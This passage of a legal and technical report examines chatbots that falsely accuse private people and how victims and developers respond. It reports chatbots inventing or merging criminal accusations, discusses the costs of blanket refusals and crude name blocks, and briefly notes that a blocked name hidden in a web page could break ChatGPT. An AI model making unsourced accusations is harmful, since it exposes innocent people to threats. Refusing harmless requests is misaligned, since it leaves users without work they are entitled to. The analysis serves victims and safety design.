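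Opponents reply that the form of storage should not matter if a user can retrieve the information by asking. Researchers have made language models reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including names and contact details. The European Data Protection Board adopted a middle position in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data from it, through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant. The authorities have to assess this model by model.

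Whether a model itself contains personal data matters less to misidentified people than the intense dispute over it suggests. No document stated that Holmen had killed anyone, so OpenAI probably had no such record to find in the model and erase. Deleting the few true facts about him could make another false answer more likely, because the model would have less information about him. His best claim concerns the false answer, which is personal data whether or not the model contains any.

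The dispute matters more when a model has learned a false rumor from its training text, because it may then be possible to extract the rumor from the model. The Board's approach could let a victim demand that the company remove the rumor from the model, while Hamburg's could let the company leave the model unchanged and only stop the answers. When retrieval merges two people, as in MacIsaac's case, the summary needs correcting rather than the model.

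### Suing in the United Kingdom

Defamation law in England and Wales is easier on claimants than American law in that it doesn't require them to prove fault or falsity. They must show that the defendant published the statement to someone else, that it referred to them and that it would lower them in the eyes of reasonable people. The defendant can then win by proving that the statement was true or by establishing another defense, such as honest opinion or publication in the public interest.

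Two old cases apply this rule to mistaken identity. In 1910 the House of Lords upheld damages for a barrister named Artemus Jones after a newspaper used his name for a character it thought was imaginary. In *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (1940), a paper truthfully reported the bigamy conviction of Harold Newstead, a man from Camberwell in London. Another Harold Newstead from Camberwell sued, and the Court of Appeal held that the paper could be liable although it had never heard of him. The jury awarded him one farthing, a quarter of a penny. A chatbot's invented or merged biography could fall under the same rule.

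A man who happens to look like a face that Grok invented might meet the objection that defeated the claim in *O'Shea v MGN* (2001). In that case, a newspaper printed an advertisement for an adult website with a photograph of a model who closely resembled the claimant. The judge accepted that people who knew her could have thought it was her, but held that making publishers liable for every lookalike would restrict free expression too much. The man would have a better argument if the company behind Grok could see that users were trying to identify a real person, since the newspaper had no reason to think of O'Shea.

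The Defamation Act 2013 added a requirement that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the claimant must show this from the statement's actual effect, and that a grave accusation is not enough by itself. Judges can infer the harm from the size of the audience, the kind of people who read the statement and what it accused the claimant of, but distress alone does not count.

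Someone in Christi Hill's position could point to a very large audience, threats and a move to a safe house. The company would reply that the original posts had done the damage before its chatbot contributed, and the public evidence cannot settle whether that is true. Holmen would have more difficulty, because nobody else is known to have seen ChatGPT's answer before he publicized it. The case of a tenant whom a landlord rejected after a private chat with a chatbot falls between these two. English courts accept that one reader can be enough if that reader's opinion matters, but the tenant would need evidence of what the landlord read.

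Several rules help the company. A claimant normally has only one year from publication to sue. If the defendant is based outside the United Kingdom, as most AI developers are, the court must be satisfied that England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for the case. In 2009 an English judge held that Google was not the publisher of an extract in its search results, because software had produced it without human involvement. An AI company would surely cite that ruling. The claimant would answer, much as the Munich judges did, that a chatbot composes its own words rather than copying someone else's, as a search extract does. Scotland also requires serious harm, while Northern Ireland does not.

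Data protection law offers a way around the serious harm test. The United Kingdom kept the rights to accuracy, correction and erasure after leaving the EU, and the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2025 that compensation claims under these rules have no threshold of seriousness, though the amounts are usually small. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has also said that how accurate a generative model must be depends on what people use it for, so a tool for writing fiction may invent things that a search assistant must not. That distinction favors claimants when the software answers questions about real people, as Google's AI Overviews do.

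## Who answers for the harassment itself

Suppose the baker in the hit-and-run example wins a court order that stops the chatbot from naming her. The order does nothing about the stranger who mentioned her daughter's school, because that message was a separate wrong by someone else. A threat is illegal whether or not the accusation behind it is true, so even the real driver could have reported one. A false accusation can also be defamatory even if nobody makes a threat. The baker may therefore have a claim against one person for the false accusation and need the police to find another who made the threats.

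### People who repeat the answer

Under English and American common law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is as liable as the person who first made it. It is no defense that a chatbot made the claim, or that the post only asked a question. In *McAlpine v Bercow* (2013), Sally Bercow had asked on Twitter why Lord McAlpine was trending, adding "innocent face", after a BBC program wrongly implicated an unnamed politician in a crime. The High Court in London held that readers would have taken this as an accusation.

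In *Monroe v Hopkins* (2017), which involved no AI, the columnist Katie Hopkins mistook the food writer Jack Monroe for somebody else and wrongly suggested on Twitter that Monroe approved of vandalizing a war memorial. Hopkins deleted the tweet within hours but did not apologize, and the court awarded Monroe £24,000 for that tweet and a later one. Hopkins had more than half a million followers, whereas a repost by an account with forty would probably fail the English test of serious harm. A claim under English law could therefore succeed against the large account that called the accusation against the baker "confirmed", but against few of the thousands who passed it on.

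In the United States, Section 230 protects users as well as platforms when they share something another person provided, but people remain liable for whatever they add themselves. In *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022), the New Hampshire Supreme Court applied this protection to people who had retweeted a defamatory post about a teacher.

When the shared text comes from a chatbot, it is unclear who provided it. If courts accept Volokh's view that the AI company provides the text, a user who pastes it without comment can argue that somebody else provided it. If they treat the chatbot as the user's tool, the user looks like the author and the company has a better defense. A user without immunity would still have to be at fault to be liable, but the notice about mistakes that helped OpenAI in *Walters* makes it harder for someone who copied an answer to argue that they took reasonable care.

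### Threats, harassment and doxxing

In England and Wales, a single message can be a crime. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offense, with up to five years in prison, to send a threat of death or serious harm if the sender intends the recipient to fear it will be carried out or is reckless about whether they will. The Act also made it an offense to knowingly send false information to cause harm, but this doesn't cover most people who share a misidentification, because they believe it.

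The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers less extreme messages and lets victims sue for damages or an injunction. It requires a course of conduct, which for one victim means at least two occasions. If a thousand strangers each send the baker one insult, it may be that none of them has legally harassed her. The Act partly closes this gap by attributing a person's conduct to anyone who helped or urged them, so whoever runs an account that keeps telling its followers to contact her could be liable for their messages.

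US federal law also punishes threats sent across state lines. The federal cyberstalking statute requires a course of conduct and an intent such as to harass or intimidate the victim. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars punishing a speaker for a threat unless they at least recklessly disregarded the risk that others would see their words as threatening violence. Strangers wrote that Christi Hill should not be alive, which an American court might well treat as protected speech. An English prosecutor could consider whether it was grossly offensive, which can be enough for an offense.

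Neither country has a general national law against doxxing. In England, prosecutors have to fit the publication of an address into harassment or stalking law. The US federal statute on publishing personal details covers groups such as federal officers, jurors and witnesses. Some states go further. Since 2024, Illinois has let victims sue anyone who publishes their details intending others to use them for harm or harassment. A man who posts the bakery's address to "warn the town" will deny that intention.

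### Notice and removal

In the European Union, the hosting exemption, now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), protects a platform from liability for its users' posts if it does not know that they are illegal and removes them promptly once it does. Anyone can send the platform a notice that gives a post's exact address and explains why the post is illegal. The notice establishes knowledge only if a careful company could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A police letter confirming that the person was not involved would probably be enough, but a bare denial may not be.

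*When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes a case against the Romanian marketplace Russmedia, where an unidentified user had posted a false advertisement about a woman with her photograph and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the hosting exemption does not release a company from its duties under the GDPR. A victim can therefore bring a data protection claim even against a platform that responded quickly.

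The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take down illegal content swiftly once they learn of it. This duty covers content that amounts to a crime, such as a threat, but not an accusation that is merely defamatory, because defamation is a civil wrong. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine platforms up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but it does not rule on individual complaints.

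A victim in England has to use the Defamation Act 2013 to challenge the accusation. The Act gives a website operator a defense if somebody else posted the statement. The operator can lose that defense if the victim cannot identify the poster and the operator does not follow a set procedure after a proper complaint.

### The June 2026 judgment on algorithms

On June 16, 2026, the Court of Justice narrowed the hosting exemption in a case about Coyote, a French driving app whose users warn one another of roadside police checks. France had allowed its authorities to ban such alerts temporarily in limited areas. Coyote objected, and a French court asked whether the company was only a host for its users' messages.

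According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), the judges ruled that an operator loses the exemption if it has either knowledge of the content or control over it. An operator has control if its algorithm goes beyond categorizing and indexing messages and determines under what conditions, how and in what order of priority the service shows them, even if no employee intervenes or knows what a message contains. An operator with control also loses the protection of the EU's ban on general monitoring duties, so national law could require it to search its users' posts for illegal content.

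This seems to describe the feed on most social networks. FitzGerald's *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* (2026) argues that the ruling, read literally, strips Europe's counterpart to Section 230 of most of its force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks courts should not read the ruling that broadly. Its *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026) points out that Coyote relayed alerts in real time and, unlike social media, did not rank or recommend posts.

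The law firm Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* explains that the judgment does not overturn an earlier ruling that a video platform can recommend videos to suit users' tastes and still count as a host. In Matheson's reading, a platform loses the hosting exemption only when its algorithm prioritizes content in the company's own interest. That line is hard to draw for social media, because a feed that shows people what they like also keeps them looking at advertisements.

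The judges were interpreting a directive from 2000, but the DSA keeps nearly the same rule. A platform that loses the exemption is not automatically liable, because the victim still has to win under national law, and the platform can contest fault and causation. The ruling does not bind courts in the United Kingdom.

A Frankfurt court applied the judgment to Facebook and Instagram on September 16, 2026. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes fake profiles and advertisements that used the name and face of Thomas Kehl, co-founder of the financial education company Finanzfluss, to promote fraudulent investments. Kehl and the company reported more than 250 of them in one month. Removal sometimes took weeks, new ones appeared almost daily, and the company needed a full-time employee to keep up. The court held Meta liable because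 its algorithms and advertising practices gave it control over the advertisements.

According to Hof's *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (2026), the Frankfurt judges named Mastodon and Bluesky as networks that could keep the exemption. Hof thinks they misunderstood Bluesky's feeds but finds their reasoning about user control useful. If other courts follow it, X's ranked feed would be in a weaker position than a feed whose order users choose. But paid advertisements are an easier case than an ordinary post accusing a stranger, because the platform takes money to show them.

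### When one company owns the bot and the platform

xAI bought X in March 2025, so Grok and the platform on which it replies belong together. The EU exemption covers information that a user provided, and the English defense covers statements that someone else posted. Neither fits Grok's own reply, which the Hamburg court in the Campact case treated as xAI's statement. Yet X may still be a mere host for a user's screenshot of that reply, so the same sentence can have two legal positions an hour apart.

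The Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it, can treat a bot as a user only if the platform does not control it. This could leave Grok's replies on X outside the duties that apply to a rival company's bot. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

Because the same company owns the chatbot and the platform, it could also issue better corrections. It can see who asked, what the chatbot answered, which posts quoted the answer and roughly how many people saw them. It could attach the correction to those posts or send it to the people who shared them. In Hill's case, Grok posted the correction separately. X did not respond when Full Fact asked for comment.

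### Police forces and employers

A police force that stays silent about a misidentification is usually safe from a lawsuit. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the police generally owe no duty in negligence to protect a person from somebody else's violence. Human rights law does require them to take reasonable steps against a real and immediate risk to life that they know or should know about. Moving Hill to a safe house was such a step, but the duty probably did not require the force to announce that she was not involved. Officers who arrest the wrong person are more exposed to lawsuits, as Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams showed.

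In Britain, an employer who dismisses someone over a viral accusation without investigating reasonably risks an unfair dismissal claim if the employee has served long enough. Most American workers have no such protection and can be dismissed for almost any reason, including a false rumor. A customer, such as the baker's hotel, can normally take its business elsewhere once its contract allows.

### Thousands of messages and one harm

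Courts usually ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose a thousand strangers write to a misidentified baker and she closes her shop out of fear. She would still have closed it if any one of them had stayed silent, so under this test no single sender caused the closure, even though together they did.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a comparable problem in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Thousands of people had viewed images of a woman's abuse as a child, and she sought nearly $3.4 million from a man convicted of possessing two of them. The Court decided that he should pay an amount reflecting his relative part in causing her losses, rather than everything or nothing. The case concerned a special statute on compensation for crime victims, so it does not govern ordinary lawsuits. Dividing a loss among many people can also make each share too small to sue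 for. If the baker lost $30,000 and a thousand senders owed equal parts, each would owe $30, which is less than the cost of filing a suit.

Hill would also have to find the people who posted about her. English and American courts can order a platform to identify an account, but the platform may hold only a disposable email address. The posts appeared in several languages, and an English judgment may be unenforceable against someone abroad. Under a 2010 law, American courts refuse to enforce foreign defamation judgments made under laws that protect speech less than US law does, unless the defendant would also have lost under American law.

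An AI company is easier to find than the people who sent the threats, but it will argue that it did not send them. Courts often treat a stranger's deliberate crime as the responsibility of that stranger alone. They make exceptions when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Crowds have threatened many wrongly named people, so a company whose chatbot publicly names a suspect can hardly call the danger unforeseeable. The company could still argue that the original rumor caused the harassment.

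### Who should bear the cost

The argument for holding the AI company liable is that it can prevent the most errors at the least expense. One change to a chatbot affects its answers to every future question, while a lawsuit against one user deters few others. The company also knows how often its product misidentifies people. But full liability would make the company pay for harm that posters and harassers caused, and it might respond by making the chatbot refuse to name anyone.

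Platforms decide how far a post travels, hold the account records and earn money from the attention. Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, objects to the Frankfurt ruling, arguing that platforms can't know about every illegal post they rank and that punishing them does not deter the fraudsters behind scam advertisements. The deterrence argument is weaker for misidentification, because many people who share a wrong name are ordinary users who believe it, and a label or a delay might stop them. But Johnson is right that a platform can't know everything. No moderator could tell from an old photograph whether Hill had been at the scene. That is a reason to make platforms liable from the moment someone supplies proof, and to make the proof easy to supply.

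Individual posters chose to accuse someone, but only the people who sent threats meant to frighten the victim, so criminal responsibility for the threats should stay with them. They are a poor source of compensation, though, because many are anonymous and few could pay for a lost business. It would be fairer to make the AI company pay for losses that its own false statement caused, such as the hotel's canceled order, and the platform pay for losses from the further spread after it received proof.

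### What a victim can do

Anyone in immediate danger should call the police first. Otherwise, saving the evidence is most urgent, because posts disappear and chatbots change their answers. A useful record includes the exact question, the full answer, the date and time, the web address and any warning on the screen. A dated note from each customer or colleague who read the answer helps prove publication and avoids Starbuck's problem of unidentified witnesses.

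The next step is a specific notice to the AI company and to each platform. The notice should quote the false sentence, give the link, state the truth and attach a document that proves it. It should also ask the company to block the same claim in other wording. Complaints to the company did not get the answer corrected for the Munich publishers, the Aachen doctor or Holmen, but the publishers' and the doctor's complaints later helped them in court.

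An official correction can persuade people who would discount the victim's denial. Hampshire police had not answered Hill's request for one by the time she gave interviews, but the Police Federation cleared her when Full Fact asked. It may therefore help to have a journalist or fact-checker ask. A narrow request, such as confirming the date someone left the force, is harder to refuse.

Victims should report threats to the police in a single file, in order, with the address of each account. An insult may look trivial on its own, but the file can show that the same person wrote twice or that one account urged others on. The police kept Hill safe by moving her, but this disrupted her life rather than her harassers'.

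An injunction is worth considering if the company keeps repeating the claim, but the chance of getting one depends on the country. Germany has been the most favorable, and London Freelance's *Google is liable as publisher of ‘AI’ output* reports that the Munich court ordered Google to pay 80 percent of the costs. English judges seldom grant an injunction before trial in a defamation case if the defendant intends to prove that the statement is true. They are more willing in harassment cases, and can make orders against unidentified people. American courts rarely forbid speech before a final judgment. An order against the AI company does not remove copies that other people have posted, so the victim has to pursue those separately.

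## Declining to name: abstention and name blocks

Court orders and takedowns come after a false accusation has spread, but a chatbot can prevent the accusation by declining to name anyone in the right cases. Abstention is declining because the evidence is too weak, while a policy refusal is declining because the developer has decided the chatbot should not answer such questions, even when it might be able to answer correctly.

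Under the grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a reply counts as an abstention if it admits ignorance or strong uncertainty, or if it points out a fault in the question. The last case matters when someone asks what a private person was convicted of, because the right reply may be that there is no sign of any conviction. *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of whether models that read images can re-identify individuals, also counts a reply as an abstention if it cites privacy or safety.

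### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a rule for abstention in the question itself. The model receives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know," and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Here t is the threshold, a confidence between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t, so the best policy is to answer only above the threshold. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A guess with a 70 percent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so saying "I don't know", which scores zero, is better.

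| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score, 70% guess | Expected score, 95% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −29 | −4 |

The first row is an ordinary test, where errors cost nothing and even a wild guess beats silence.

### How sure a system should be before it accuses someone

The right threshold t depends on how much harm an error does. If a correct answer does good b and a wrong one does harm h, answering is worthwhile when p · b is greater than (1 − p) · h, so t should be h/(h + b). For a trivia question, b and h are similar, so t is about 0.5. Under the old legal maxim that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent person suffer, h is ten times b, so t is about 0.91.

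A chatbot should need more than that to accuse a private person. A criminal court hears the defendant before it decides, but the baker in the hit-and-run example had no chance to reply before the chatbot named her. The benefit of a correct answer is also small, since the man who asked could have sent the video to the police. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold t is 0.99, and that ratio seems low for someone who loses a business and receives threats. The user's willingness to take a chance shouldn't set the threshold, because the user doesn't bear the loss. A lower threshold makes sense for claims about officials' public conduct, where silence also does harm.

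It is hard to verify that a system meets such a high threshold. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 of its accusations are false, a tester would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors. For 1 in 1,000, the number is about 3,000. A sensible rule therefore also requires a reliable source that makes the accusation and clearly refers to this person. Without one, the chatbot should decline, however confident it is.

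### Training a model to abstain

Developers can ask a model many questions with known answers, find those it keeps getting wrong, and train it to answer them with "I don't know." They hope the model will then also decline similar questions it has never seen. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies during training, to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The trained model matched or beat much larger models without this training. A model trained this way could respond to a common name by asking for the person's town or occupation.

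*Abstain-R1* reports that larger models are not reliably better at abstaining. *EARS* (2026) summarizes a 2025 benchmark in which even strong reasoning models frequently answered when they should have abstained.

Trained abstention can also be fragile. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 to answer or decline according to a stated threshold. The model did not consistently follow thresholds that were not in its training, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining.

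Moon also tested whether models follow a stated threshold without special training, using 12 versions of four small open models, and found that the threshold had little effect. At a threshold of 0.75, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. But with that instruction in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold slightly lowered abstention. One model responded inconsistently to up to 40 percent of the questions, for example by abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

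Better models respond to the stated threshold, but too weakly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Yet when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know".

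A model that is given no confidence threshold for answering uses its own default. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the open model Gemma 3 27B answered unless its confidence was below about 39 percent. If it applied the same default to accusations, it could make one that was more likely to be false than true.

### Checking whether repeated answers agree

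If a model is inventing an answer, asking again will often produce a different one, as it did with the three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai. Software can therefore generate several answers and decline to respond if they conflict. Kalai and colleagues tried the simplest version on their four models. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent, and the software replaced inconsistent ones with "I don't know." The table gives the results without any stated threshold, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

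| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for the first three models and one third for Claude. It also removed some correct answers, which would lower a model's place in an accuracy ranking. Even with the check, only 87 percent of Gemini's answers and 63 percent of Claude's were correct, far below the 99 percent that an accusation should need.

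The errors that remain after checking whether a model's answers agree are mostly ones it makes every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that such checks can miss consistent systematic errors. Retrieval makes this worse for private people. If the software fetches the same twenty posts about a baker each time, every answer will name her because the posts do, even if they are wrong.

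### Statistical guarantees on error

A developer can also control abstention from outside the model, using separate software that gives each answer a confidence score and withholds those that score too low. To choose the cutoff, the developer runs the system on a set of questions with known answers, for example 1,000 of them, and finds the score at which no more than 1 percent of the questions get a wrong answer. Conformal prediction methods turn this procedure into a guarantee that the expected error rate will stay within the chosen limit, provided new questions come from the same mix as the test questions.

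Questions about a crime committed an hour ago differ in mix from those in a trivia set. Moon found a similar problem when applying a cutoff chosen on one set of trivia questions to another whose subjects ranged from famous to obscure. At t = 0.75, that cutoff did worse than letting the model write "I abstain."

The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over all questions. Suppose one question in 1,000 asks whether a particular private person committed a crime. A system could answer every such question with a false accusation and add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall error rate, well within a limit of 1 percent. A guarantee that protects private people would need a separate test set of questions about them.

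### Checking that the source means this person

For a chatbot with retrieval, the most useful safeguard is probably to check the cited page. The software would confirm that the page contains the accusation and that the person it describes has the same name as the person in the question, at least one other matching detail, such as age, town or occupation, and no conflicting ones. The accusation against Ashley MacIsaac should have failed this test because of his age and home. The life sentence that Google allegedly attributed to Wikipedia in James Keene's case should also have failed, because Keene says the article did not mention it.

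The check can fail when two people share many details, like the two Harold Newsteads of Camberwell. It also fails when a false rumor correctly identifies the person it accuses. On the first night of the Nowak rumor, posts gave Christi Hill's name, photograph and former employer, so all the details matched. A stricter version would accept an accusation only from a court record, an official statement or an edited news report, and would count a thousand reposts as one source. No such source accused Hill that night, so the chatbot would have declined to name her.

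This stricter check would keep chatbots silent about some true accusations for hours or days. It would still fail when an authority is wrong, as Sri Lankan police were about Amara Majeed.

### How often current models answer wrongly or decline

The best recent models are much better at declining to answer than those of a year ago. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. In autumn 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. The Decoder reported rates of 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 81 percent for GPT-5.1 and 64 percent for Grok 4 on the benchmark's 2025 version. The questions have changed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

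A company can still choose a model that answers more questions correctly but also guesses more. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and 11 percent hallucination rate imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. The net score subtracts one point for each error, which corresponds to t = 0.5. If it subtracted nine points instead, Carbon would score about +18 and Fable about −130. Fable might have declined more often if it had been told of such a penalty, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.

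The same model can behave very differently depending on what it is told about errors. In the test of OpenAI's smaller models by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini answered 77 percent of the questions wrongly and declined 3 percent, while the newer GPT-5-mini answered 21 percent wrongly and declined 63 percent. o4-mini was better on accuracy alone, with 21 percent right against 16 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini always to make its best guess, it declined almost no questions and its error rate rose to 77 percent.

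Techzine reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 19 percent on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people. OpenAI could not explain why its reasoning model o3 made more claims than its predecessor, and therefore more right and more wrong ones. PersonQA uses publicly available facts, so it does little to measure how models answer questions about people who have almost no public record.

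*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a test on pairs of scientists, in which every model setting erred more often when the wrong candidate was the less famous of the two. GPT at high effort was wrong 14 percent of the time in those cases and 8 percent of the time when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Being the less famous of two people therefore does not protect someone from receiving the other's biography, although all of these scientists were well known enough to have Wikipedia pages.

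*PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that do not exist and finds that models behave much as they do with rare ones. To test models on unknown people, a tester could similarly invent several thousand people, ask whether each has a criminal record and count the accusations, all of which would be false. This would avoid collecting real people's records, but the tester would need to check that no invented name and town matched a real person.

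### What the companies' policies cover

The leading companies have different rules on naming people in photographs. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early model that could read pictures, reports that the company trained it to refuse requests to identify people, and that it refused more than 98 percent of the time in internal tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude refuses to name people from their pictures, and instructions Anthropic published in 2024 told it to act as if it could not recognize any face. Google's developer documentation is looser, describing its Gemini models as not meant for identifying people who are not celebrities. xAI's acceptable use policy forbids users to violate other people's privacy, which leaves the responsibility with the person asking.

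There are few outside tests of these rules. *MMPB* (2025) showed models a labeled photograph of a person and then asked whether that person appeared in another picture. GPT-4o answered "Unknown" even though the user had supplied the name. When asked why, it cited safety rules, which is weak evidence of the cause. In the *Mandela-Bench* test of famous images, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized most of the people, which fits Google's exception for celebrities. Neither test compares the four companies on photographs of private people.

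A ban on recognizing faces would also have missed several of the known cases. Grok apparently took Hill's name from posts, and falsely named the woman in the Texas flood case by tagging an account. A rule against linking a private person to wrongdoing without a reliable source would have helped, whether the name came from a face, a caption or a search.

The companies' rules on allegations are vaguer. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. It does not specify how much worse a false accusation is than a wrong date. Anthropic's 2024 instructions told Claude to warn of possible hallucination when asked about a very obscure person, but did not tell it to decline. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app cover inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's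 health, safety or finances, but do not mention reputation. A July 2025 update encouraged Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated.

*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, comes closest to a shared standard. A response fails its defamation test if it is verifiably false and likely to damage the reputation of a living person. Damaging information that appears to be true can pass. The test therefore misses rumors that nobody can yet check, such as the one about Hill on its first night. A stricter test would also fail responses that repeat an accusation without a source.

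### What refusing costs

Blind people lose the most from a blanket refusal to discuss faces. OpenAI's 2023 system card describes testing with Be My Eyes, an app that describes surroundings to blind and low-vision users. Some of these users wanted to know what they and the people they met looked like. A system can describe a face without naming the person, and it can read out a name tag or a caption. Comparing a new picture with one the user has labeled "my sister" would also be useful, but *MMPB* found that GPT-4o would not do it.

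Families of missing people and investigative journalists have stronger reasons to identify an unknown face. A reporter might want to identify a soldier in a video of a killing, or check whether a company director has a fraud conviction under an earlier name. A chatbot that declines to discuss any allegation also protects people who want the public to forget true ones. Families and journalists can often do without a general chatbot's guess, because they need evidence they could publish or give to the police. A list of relevant records, with the reasons for thinking each refers to the same person, would be more useful to them than a bare name and less dangerous to a stranger.

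Refusing everything about private people would block harmless requests, such as finding a plumber's address or the author of a local history. The threshold for answering should therefore depend on the claim, low for a plumber's opening hours and very high for an accusation of theft.

### Names that ChatGPT would not produce

In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT ended any conversation that involved the name "David Mayer." 404 Media reported that it replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and showed an error message. Asking it to read the name backwards did not help. Users soon found that other names had the same effect, including those of the Australian mayor Brian Hood and the American law professor Jonathan Turley.

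An Ars Technica report carried by the AI Incident Database traced the behavior to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before the user saw it. Hood had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been imprisoned over a bribery scandal in which he was the whistleblower. According to TechSpot, OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements about Hood, and did so by blocking his name. ChatGPT had also falsely accused Turley, citing a Washington Post article.

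Blocking Hood's name is the crudest kind of abstention, because it involves no estimate of confidence and no check on what the answer contains. It prevents ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but also from explaining that Hood exposed the bribery. The software developer Willison (2024) pointed out that the block affected the ChatGPT apps but not OpenAI's programming interface, so other companies' products could still receive text about Hood from the same models.

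A name block meant to protect one person also makes it impossible to discuss anyone else who shares the name. It was unclear which David Mayer OpenAI's filter was meant for. OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake, and later lifted the block. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Blocks Certain Names, Raising Concerns Over AI Content Filters* lists teachers and developers among those who could have problems. A teacher who asked for help with a class list containing a blocked name would get an error.

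Outsiders could also exploit the block, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* flags as a potential vulnerability. A website owner might hide a blocked name in a page so that ChatGPT stops working whenever it reads the page.

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* treats the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. People with true but embarrassing histories can make such threats, just as they can send legal notices. Blocking the claim instead of the name would do less damage. A filter for statements that link Hood with a conviction would still allow discussion of the rest of his career. The filter would have to recognize the accusation however it was worded, and it would not catch a new false accusation.

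### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

Google went further in November 2025 and removed Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download, from AI Studio, its website for developers. US senator Marsha Blackburn had written to the company that Gemma falsely accused her of a serious crime and supplied links that did not support the claim. Google removed Gemma from the site within days, saying that people who were not developers had been asking it factual questions, which it was not designed to answer.

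The withdrawal removed the easiest way for an ordinary person to get a false accusation from Gemma. It did not correct the model, which developers could still use through Google's programming interface, and Google could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The withdrawal also followed a complaint from a senator, whereas Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who held no office, received a standard reply from OpenAI.

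### Whether a correction survives a new model

If a company retrains a model to stop making a claim, the correction can disappear when the company builds the next model from scratch, because the new model never had that training. A filter outside the model lasts as long as the company keeps it in its software. ChatGPT still blocked Hood's name about twenty months after his 2023 complaint, even though OpenAI had replaced the underlying model by then. This does not show whether the newer model would have made the false claim without the block.

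A correction to retrieval can work for one search and fail for another. Google's fix for MacIsaac worked for searches of his name alone but failed when a reporter added a town. James Keene alleges that false statements about him returned months after Google had privately apologized. If he is right, Google either fixed one answer without addressing its cause or lost the fix in a later software change.

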